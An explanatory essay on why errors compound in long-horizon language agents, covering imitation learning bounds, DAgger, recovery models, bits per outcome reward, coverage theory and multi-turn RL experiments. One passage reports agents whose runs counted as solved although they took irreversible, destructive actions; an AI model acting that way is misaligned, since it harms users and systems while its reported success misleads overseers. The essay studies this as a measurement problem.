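In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how errors compound when a learner imitates an expert, and tested remedies on a 3D racing game and a version of Mario Bros. An expert driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of the car halfway onto the grass. A learner that drifts there has little to imitate, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further.

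Suppose that the learner errs at rate $e$ in the situations that the expert visits, and that after its first error it gets every later step wrong. An error at step 1 spoils all $T$ steps, one at step 2 spoils $T-1$, and so on. For small values of $eT$, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore about

$$e\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, and every step after its first error is also wrong. It then averages 0.5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 48 in a 1,000-step task, nearly a hundred times as many for a task ten times as long. Ross and Bagnell's general bound on how much worse an imitating model does than its expert is $eT^2$, where $e$ is the error rate per step and $T$ is the number of steps. For some problems the gap does grow with the square of $T$.

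This worst case assumes that the learner can't act sensibly in situations missing from its recordings. A pre-trained language model may act sensibly in situations its fine-tuning examples never contained, because its pre-training text describes a great many failed tests and crashed programs. In these terms, Schulman claims that good language models generalise well enough to be far from the worst case. The theorem can't settle whether this is true, because the answer depends on how often a model errs after its first mistake, which only experiments can measure.

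### Practice in situations of one's own making

An obvious remedy is to train the learner in the situations that its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
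2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that the learner reached.
4. The program adds these answers to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything, and returns to the second step.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most about

$$u\,e\,T$$

plus a constant. Here $e$ is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that came up during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The cost grows in proportion to $T$ only if $u$ stays small as tasks get longer. This is the recoverability condition. If the expert can always steer back onto the road within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the 1,000-step task above costs about half a wrong step instead of 48. If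 the car has gone over a cliff, even the expert can't help. Then $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again.

The comparison of 48 with one half slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because it keeps $e$ the same. The learner also has to handle the situations that follow a mistake, and those may well be harder.

On-policy reinforcement learning, in which the current model makes the attempts it learns from, also trains the model in situations its own actions led to. But no expert supplies the right action, so the model has to recover by itself at least occasionally before the reward can reinforce recovery. The reasoning behind DAgger therefore supports reinforcement learning on whole tasks, but DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over. The on-policy distillation that Tai and colleagues used in their first rounds is closer to DAgger, because a larger model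 assesses every token of the agent's own attempts.

Experiments can partly test whether the recoverability condition holds for language agents. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) let a teacher model take over late in a student model's attempts, at points where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish tasks from there, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same point. Many of the student's mistakes were therefore reversible, at least for a stronger model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied DAgger to software repair by mixing the teacher's and the student's turns within an attempt. At both 4 and 8 billion parameters, its agents did better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or on-policy distillation. The paper attributes this partly to better recovery.

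### When imitation may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found plain imitation less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, the objective behind next-token prediction. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

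$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear in the bound. If the only reward is one point for success at the end, $R$ is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, not its square.

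The proof works because it considers whole attempts instead of single steps. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 5 per cent of attempts, each complete demonstration has a 5 per cent chance of showing a departure. The chance that none of 100 demonstrations shows one is 0.6 per cent, whether an attempt takes 10 steps or 10,000. A policy that departs in few attempts can't lose much reward, because each such attempt can lose at most its whole reward.

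This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who fix the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. Their simplified tests on language generation mostly showed the same result, though less clearly.

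They also prove that, under their conditions, practice in the learner's own situations brings no general improvement over imitation, even when errors are recoverable. The case for such practice therefore depends on whether those conditions hold. Language models easily meet one of them because they use the same parameters at every step. But if the expert chooses its actions partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

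The most doubtful condition for language agents is that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters that imitates a much larger one probably can't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines this case and finds that errors can again compound, and that efficient algorithms can reduce the problem only up to a limit. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and found that behaviour cloning got markedly worse with length, and DAgger less so. It suggests that the learner's inability to match the expert was a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

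*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result, in which errors grow exponentially with the horizon. The result concerns actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles, so it matters more for robots than for agents that type commands.

### Adding recovery to the arithmetic

These bounds compare methods of training, but they don't give the odds that a particular agent will finish. The first model can do that with one extra number. Suppose that an agent is either on track or off track. On track, it slips with a probability of 1 per cent at each step. Off track, it gets back with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. Success means being on track at the end. If $x_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

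$$x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + 0.10\,(1-x_t)$$

The chance settles where slips and recoveries balance:

$$x = \frac{0.10}{0.01+0.10} \approx 0.91$$

An agent that starts on track settles within a few dozen steps to a 91 per cent chance of being on track, which is the same at 100 steps as at 10,000. Without recovery, an agent with the same slip rate has a 37 per cent chance of still being on track at 100 steps.

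That is too optimistic, because some errors are irreversible. Suppose one error in ten is irreversible, so that the agent makes a fatal error on 0.1 per cent of its on-track steps and a recoverable one on 0.9 per cent. The table compares this agent with some variations.

| Slip rate 1% in every row | On track at 100 steps | On track at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 37% | 0.004% |
| All slips recoverable, recovery rate 10% | 91% | 91% |
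| One slip in ten irreversible, recovery rate 10% | 84% | 37% |
| One slip in ten irreversible, recovery rate 20% | 87% | 37% |
| One slip in twenty irreversible, recovery rate 10% | 87% | 58% |

At 100 steps, doubling the recovery rate helps as much as halving the share of irreversible slips. At 1,000 steps, faster recovery makes almost no difference, while halving the irreversible slips raises the chance of success from 37 to 58 per cent. Recoverable slips do roughly the same harm however long the task is, but irreversible ones accumulate, so they eventually decide the outcome even though they are rare. The chance of success still decays exponentially, as LeCun argued, but about a tenth as fast.

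Recovery matters more if unrepaired errors can become irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that introduces an error at 3 per cent of steps, where an unrepaired error turns into failure at 5 per cent of steps. If the agent repairs errors at 10 per cent of steps, it is still on track after 100 steps about 36 per cent of the time. If it repairs them at 50 per cent of steps, this rises to about 73 per cent. In ReflectPO's example, an agent set a spending limit in the wrong currency but noticed before it had spent the money, when the error could still be reversed.

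### What the model leaves out

Agents probably don't recover from errors at a constant rate. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed 1,202 errors by agents operating a desktop computer, and the agents recovered from 55 per cent of them. The typical recovery took two steps and the longest took 78. At a constant rate of 10 per cent per step, the typical recovery would take seven steps, and agents would repair nine errors in ten within 22 steps. Instead, agents seem to fix some errors almost at once and never notice others.

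In the two-state model, an agent that has just recovered also has the same slip rate as one that never erred. But earlier errors stay in the context, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that steps in software tasks were wrong far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. If the first step fails at rate $q$ and each earlier error adds $c$ to the later failure rate, then step $t$ fails at a rate of about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $q$ at 1 per cent and $c$ at 0.02, the rate reaches 2.6 per cent by step 50. The paper did not fit these quantities to data, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect.

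Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose that an agent without recovery succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps on easy tasks and 98.1 per cent on hard ones, and that half of its tasks are easy. Its average is 99 per cent per step, which would imply a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps. It would actually complete 42 per cent of 200-step tasks, and almost all of those would be easy ones. A hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far) fitted to all its attempts together would fall over time, although the agent never became more reliable.

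Recovery also takes time. If the agent makes progress only while on track, the first recoverable version needs about 110 steps on average to do 100 steps' worth of work, which matters when the number of interactions is fixed. Real attempts have no set length, since the agent decides when to submit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) handles this by fitting a larger chain of states to recorded attempts. The chain can end in success or fatal failure, and it is used to estimate which of the two the agent will reach.

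An agent can complete a task and still do harm along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports between 3 and 14 runs that counted as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. Both a success rate and an outcome reward that checked only the finished task would count those runs as successes.

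## Theory: how much a success-or-failure signal can teach

An outcome reward also gives the model little information about what to change, because it reduces a whole attempt to one number, often 1 or 0. If a long project yields only one such number after hours of work, Schulman's expectation of easy gains looks doubtful.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses bits to compare pre-training with reinforcement learning.

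Language models choose each token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000, so specifying one with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, this drops to about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000, so training on such problems yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that an attempt at such a task needs about a million output tokens,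 in which case training on these tasks would yield less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. Some bits are also hardly worth learning, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas success at a task nearly always matters to the person who set it. Ord still thinks a gap of this size probably has practical effects, and suspects that it makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrower.

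### The success rate matters too

An attempt yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 1 per cent, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure provides about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

Group training has the same weakness, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of $G$ independent attempts contains both outcomes:

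$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

The figures are the same for success rates of 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent, except that groups with only one outcome then nearly always consist of successes. Larger groups are more likely to include both successes and failures, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out. At a 20 per cent success rate, 41 per cent of groups of four have only one outcome, compared with 3 per cent of groups of sixteen. But at a 1 per cent success rate, a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of including a success.

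Groups with both outcomes don't all teach equally much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the GRPO update for that task (before clipping) is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}\right)$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average change in the weights that would make the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar s_{-}$ the same for the failures. The factor in front is the spread of the rewards. It is 0.5 if four of eight attempts succeed and 0.33 if only one does. Without GRPO's division by the spread, the gap would be wider still.

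To let the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) suggests giving each failure an advantage of −1, whatever the rest of the group did. Eight failures then push the model away from all eight attempts, which on average makes success slightly more likely. This average effect also tends to shrink as success gets rarer, because ruling out eight wrong ways to fix a bug helps very little when there are millions of others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead gives the model guidance on such tasks, because any rise in the success rate above zero makes groups with both outcomes possible. ReflectPO's hints after a mistake plausibly help in the same way.

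A group of attempts can include both successes and failures but still miss a rare way of succeeding. Suppose that half of a coding agent's attempts succeed, and that 2 per cent of all attempts succeed because the agent notices a mistake and repairs it. By a formula from Plyusov and colleagues, 84 per cent of groups of eight will contain both outcomes but no repair. The share is 48 per cent for groups of two, which often have only one outcome, and 52 per cent for groups of 32, which more often include a repair. Training on groups without a repair can make the usual solutions more likely and the rare one less likely. Plyusov and colleagues therefore gave less weight to groups with many successes. With a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent.

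### An unfair comparison

In supervised learning the model sees the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward it learns only whether its own answer was right. Seeing the right answer must be at least as informative, because anyone who knows it can also check the guess. The information in seeing a right answer that had probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, and the entropy of the pass-or-fail result is $h(p)$. Comparing these two quantities at each success rate is misleading. At 1 per cent the comparison gives supervised learning 6.6 bits and reinforcement learning 0.08, but at 90 per cent it gives 0.15 and 0.47, which wrongly puts reinforcement learning ahead.

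The error is to compare the surprise of one particular outcome with an average over outcomes. A fair comparison averages both, and the result then depends on how many answers are possible. If there are only two, the methods are equally informative, since ruling out one answer identifies the other. If there are a hundred equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives 6.6 bits and testing a guess gives 0.08 on average. Supervised learning never gives less information per example, contrary to what the first comparison suggested. A long project has an enormous number of possible solutions, so a pass-or-fail signal still gives far less information than seeing a correct solution.

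### Why a few bits can be enough

The training still works, however. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained an already tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The best run raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent in at most about 312 updates.

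One explanation extends Ord's point about the value of bits. Next-token prediction trains a model on everything in the text, including spelling, style and names, but only a little of that affects whether a program will run. The rest is noise for this task and can obscure the useful part. An outcome reward contains far less information, but nearly all of it concerns success. This would explain why models improve quickly on the trained task. It would also explain why the training needs a capable model to start with, since a few relevant bits can adjust a skill but are too few to teach a language. The argument includes no measure of relevance, so it can't be used to predict how large the gains will be.

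Developers can also add information by giving partial credit. In principle, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Jayadas and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with two that gave credit for matching words. If the reference answer is "New York City", "New York" scores 0 under the first and 0.8 under the others. The all-or-nothing reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the researchers counted only exactly correct answers. They had expected the form of the reward to matter more for small models, which start with less useful behaviour to reinforce.

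However, partial credit can do worse than an all-or-nothing reward. In one cited experiment with models of 3 billion parameters and more, this happened because the models stopped giving final answers. Partial credit did better in another experiment at 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. For a long project, someone also has to decide what counts as partial success.

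The most important reply is that a well pre-trained model may need only a few bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, which Schulman's team wrote after he moved to Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning takes in about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning when attempts run to thousands of tokens. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the success-or-failure signals carried at most about 320,000 bits. A model should need few adjustable weights to store so little information. The team tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, training just a small add-on with about 3 million parameters. The model learned as well as it did when they trained all its weights.

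By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained on 5.3 million attempts, received at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes a small adjustment to the model's existing knowledge. They come from mathematics problems answered in a single reply, so we can't infer from them how many bits a long task with tools requires.

A model can need many attempts to learn a few bits from a success-or-failure signal. Suppose it uses a workable strategy once in 1,000 attempts. Identifying that strategy takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024. But at this success rate, an attempt yields only 0.011 bits on average, and the model needs about 1,000 attempts to find its first success. The number of attempts needed depends on how likely the model already was to try the strategy.

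### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a model already gives to good answers before reinforcement learning begins. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how far a model falls short of it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a source of good answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\hat\pi$ is the model, and $N$ is the number of attempts allowed. The formula gives the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is. A low value is good, despite the name. If the source produces a certain repair 20 per cent of the time and the model 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 200, so the model covers that repair when $N$ is 1,000 but not when $N$ is 100.

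Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity determines how well "best-of-N" sampling works, in which a program draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best. The loss in success compared with the source is $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, up to constant factors. They say the link to methods such as GRPO is less well understood, although researchers think those methods also need some form of coverage.

Prediction loss can mislead because it is an average. Apart from a constant, it measures the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, so a model can do well on it while missing some good answers almost entirely. Consider two models:

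- Model A makes every good answer 8 times less likely than the source does, which costs it 3 bits per answer.
- Model B matches the source on 95 per cent of good answers but makes the other 5 per cent about a trillion times less likely, which costs it 2 bits on average.

Model B is the better predictor, but with a budget of 16 attempts, model A covers everything while model B misses 5 per cent, which might be the edge cases. Chen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models on a graph puzzle. Prediction kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$, coverage was the better indicator of success within $N$ attempts.

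Loss is even less informative for long answers because it adds up over tokens. The simplest coverage guarantee limits the shortfall after $N$ attempts to the model's total excess loss divided by $\log(N/e)$. If a model has an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, it would take more than $10^{43}$ attempts for this bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10 per cent.

Their main theorem gives a much better guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model that best fits $n$ training examples satisfies

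$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log K(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log K(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

$K(\varepsilon)$ is the number of representative models needed to approximate every candidate model to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability, $c$ is a constant, and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. The first term reflects how precisely the data identify the right model, and it shrinks as the budget of attempts grows. The second reflects good answers missed because there was too little data. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answer. Next-token prediction can give a model good coverage of long answers even when its total loss on them is large. In the graph puzzle, the excess loss remaining after training grew in proportion to length, but the coverage shortfall didn't grow.

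The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the source exactly and that training finds the best fit. For one simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues show that an ordinary training algorithm can produce coverage that worsens with length, and that rescaling its updates fixes this. Length can also matter because their result for richer models depends on a quantity that roughly counts the tokens where the text could have gone several ways. Most tokens in a program are predictable, but an agent makes a new decision with each command, so this quantity probably grows as the agent's project gets longer.

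The training text must also contain good answers. In his argument about recovery, Schulman assumed that a diverse dataset includes a few examples of recovering from mistakes. Coverage makes this assumption precise, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it holds.

### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine how much a better learning algorithm could make up for a weak starting model. They use a stricter measure of coverage, based on the worst case:

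$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^{\star}$ is the best policy once a penalty for moving away from it is included. Informally, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance.

Their result separates the number of answers that receive a score from the number that the model has to generate. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can keep the first number small even if coverage is poor. The second number is at least about

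$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\,e^{R/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The proof imagines one good answer hidden among a great many. The algorithm can either search an enormous space of possible models or keep drawing from the starting model until the answer appears. This is a worst case for a simplified class of models, but it suggests that no algorithm can fully replace a good starting point. The distinction offers little comfort to someone training an agent, because generating attempts already takes up so much of the training time.

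Exploring step by step can take much less work. If a task needs 50 correct steps and the agent gets each right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. An agent that could return to any point and explore from there would have an 80 per cent chance of success on each try at a step. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove a version of this for tokens, in which the work required depends on coverage of each token instead of the whole answer. Their result needs extra assumptions about the best policy, and the agent must be able to return to earlier points. ReTRAIL and ReflectPO allow this during training by restoring saved states.

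### What the theory predicts about pre-training

A model with better coverage should need fewer attempts to learn a task, and the reduction should be largest where success is rare. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent cuts the average number of attempts needed for a first success from 1,000 to 100, while raising it from 10 to 50 per cent cuts that number only from 10 to 2.

Long tasks magnify small differences between starting models. On a 500-step task where every error is fatal, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right succeeds in 0.7 per cent of attempts, so 5 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. A model that gets 99.5 per cent right succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of its groups contain both. Halving the error rate therefore gives about ten times as many groups to learn from. A modest improvement in pre-training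 could decide whether reinforcement learning on a long project gets started.

How much the signal can teach about recovery depends on how often the starting model gets back on track by itself. In Li and Cai's tests, Qwen3-8B corrected all its errors in 14 per cent of the attempts that contained any. If those attempts succeeded and the other attempts with errors failed, about 70 per cent of groups of eight attempts with errors would include both successes and failures. Common kinds of recovery may therefore need little extra data, as Schulman expected. But a kind of recovery that the model almost never attempts would still take a lot of data to learn, even if the model predicts text very well.

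These calculations treat each task separately. Schulman also expected a model to apply a few examples of error recovery in one kind of work to other kinds. Such transfer would raise the success rate on tasks the model hadn't practised, but we can't determine the size of that effect from the bit counts or the coverage theorems.

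## Training experiments: what multi-step reinforcement learning changes in an agent

Experiments are needed to show how much a model gains from training on whole tasks and which of its abilities improve. The most direct test is to train one copy of a model to give good single replies and another to do well over a whole interaction, then compare them on the same tasks. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, reports that multi-turn preference tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether single-turn tuning would have done as well.

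### Single replies and whole conversations

*Regressing the Relative Future* makes this comparison for conversations of up to five turns. Its experiments train Meta's instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while a larger Llama model simulates the user. The paper's method, REFUEL, has the current model hold a conversation, then continue it a second time from a randomly chosen turn. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and training favours the reply at that turn that led to the higher-scoring one.

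Other versions use nearly the same training rule but take the earlier turns from an existing dataset, train only the last reply, or do both. GPT-4 compared each version's conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts.

| Source of earlier turns | What training covers | Win rate at turn 1 (%) | Win rate at turn 5 (%) | Average over five turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last reply only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
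| Dataset | Any reply and what follows it | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model itself | Last reply only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The model itself | Any reply and what follows it (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The top row shows a standard way of applying single-turn preference tuning to conversations. It produced the best opening replies of any trained version, but by the fourth turn it did slightly worse than the original model. Training the model on turns that followed its own earlier replies added about two and a half points to the average, and so did scoring each reply by what followed. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the gaps between neighbouring rows are uncertain. However, both changes also raised the average with two other training rules.

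Scoring replies by their later consequences can also backfire when the earlier turns come from a dataset. In another test, where the user's questions came from a fixed list, the version trained this way won only 34.4 per cent of comparisons, against 73.4 per cent for last-reply training on the model's own conversations and 79.6 per cent for REFUEL. The paper suggests that the same mismatch, between the conversations in the dataset and the ones the model actually gets into, explains why models could not correct their own mistakes in mathematics, a failure Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024.

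*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* found a similar advantage for training on comparisons of whole conversations, in a simulation where a teacher guides a student through a topic. The paper's explanation fits Schulman's example of clarifying questions, whose value a rater can't judge from a single message.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming task in which the agent can ask for missing information. The agent gets a description of a Python function that leaves out details such as how to treat edge cases. It can talk to a simulated user for up to ten rounds, and succeeds if its final function passes ten hidden tests. Without further training, an already tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time when it had to write the function at once and 22.4 per cent when it could ask questions first. Training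 the model to imitate its own successful conversations raised the 22.4 per cent figure to 28.2 per cent, and preference tuning on pairs of whole conversations raised it to 34.4 per cent.

SWEET-RL, which trains a second model to judge each turn, reached 40.4 per cent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge has access to the correct function during training. Without it, the result fell to 31.2 per cent, below the simpler preference method, so the gain from judging individual turns depended on having the correct function. All the trained agents learned from whole conversations, so the experiment can't show how single-turn training would have performed.

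*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) includes a single-turn version of its training, in six negotiation games. The agent and its opponent both start as an already tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and only the agent learns. The agent gets a reward when the negotiation ends, and the reward shrinks by a tenth with each turn. The single-turn version applies GRPO to each message and ignores everything that happens after it.

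Their own method, IterPO, also trains on one message at a time. Before doing so, it fits a model to recorded negotiations that predicts the eventual reward after a given message, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for message $a$ in situation $s$ under the current policy $\pi$. This prediction then serves as the reward for each message. If a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

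in every situation, it does at least as well as the old one over whole negotiations. The guarantee needs exact predictions, which no trained model provides. Still, it makes clear that an update can cover a single message and count as multi-step training, provided that the score includes the later consequences.

| Average discounted reward | Used goods | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project alliance |
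|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Single-turn GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Multi-turn PPO | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| ArCHer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

IterPO beat single-turn training most clearly on the project alliance and on dividing items. The two methods performed about equally on used goods and camping supplies, and the gap on the other games was small compared with the variation between the three runs. IterPO's agents proposed complete deals sooner. In the item and job games, they also revealed less about what they wanted and conceded on issues that mattered less to them.

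Single-turn training beat multi-turn PPO in all six games, so a multi-turn objective does not by itself guarantee better results. ArCHer, a 2024 method with one critic for whole replies and a separate training step for tokens, beat single-turn training in three games and lost to it in three. Jiang and colleagues used a variant of ArCHer that learns from recorded data. Unlike ordinary preference tuning, their single-turn training does not use ratings of messages. It rewards only a message that ends the negotiation, which makes it unusually short-sighted.

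These experiments moderately support Schulman's first claim. Training that accounts for later turns usually improves performance in those turns, but the gains depend heavily on the method. The experiments also tested conversations in which a language model played the other side, not long projects with tools.

### Ordinary steps and steps after a mistake

A higher score doesn't tell us what an agent has started doing differently. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined this one step at a time. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO and a success-or-failure reward, in four environments:

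- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, using at most 70 moves.
- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail, and revises the program, with at most 10 submissions.
- BFCL requires calls to software tools over at most 24 turns.
- InterCode-SQL requires queries to a database, again over at most 10 turns.

The experiments compared the trained agents only with the tuned models they started from. The results therefore show what multi-step reinforcement learning adds to an ordinary tuned model, but not what the same amount of single-turn training would have added.

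To compare single decisions, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter model from before and after training into identical situations, with the same history. Half the situations came from each model's attempts. Each model proposed 16 next actions per situation, and the researchers averaged the scores of those actions. For DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed. FrozenLake is simple enough to calculate the exact value of every move:

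$$Q^{*}_{n}(s,a)=r(s,a)+0.95\,\max_{a'}Q^{*}_{n-1}(s',a')$$

Here $n$ is the number of moves left, $r$ is the reward for the move, and $s'$ is the square it leads to. The value is calculated for perfect play from then on. If only the goal earns a reward, a detour of two moves reduces the value by about 10 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the comparison just after an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program so that it passed fewer tests.

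| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error in which the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Success when continuing after an error, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were no better on average and slightly worse in some cases. After an error, it chose better about two times in three. This difference in single decisions is more convincing evidence of better recovery than the success rates, which are weak evidence on their own because the trained model also succeeds more often from the start of a task.

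The trained model was also behind early in an attempt and ahead later. This may be the same effect, since attempts that last longer are more likely to contain mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues tracked the change during training on a fixed set of 512 situations. In DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097. All 512 situations came from the starting model's attempts, which puts the trained model at a disadvantage, but the comparison with situations from both models also showed no general improvement.

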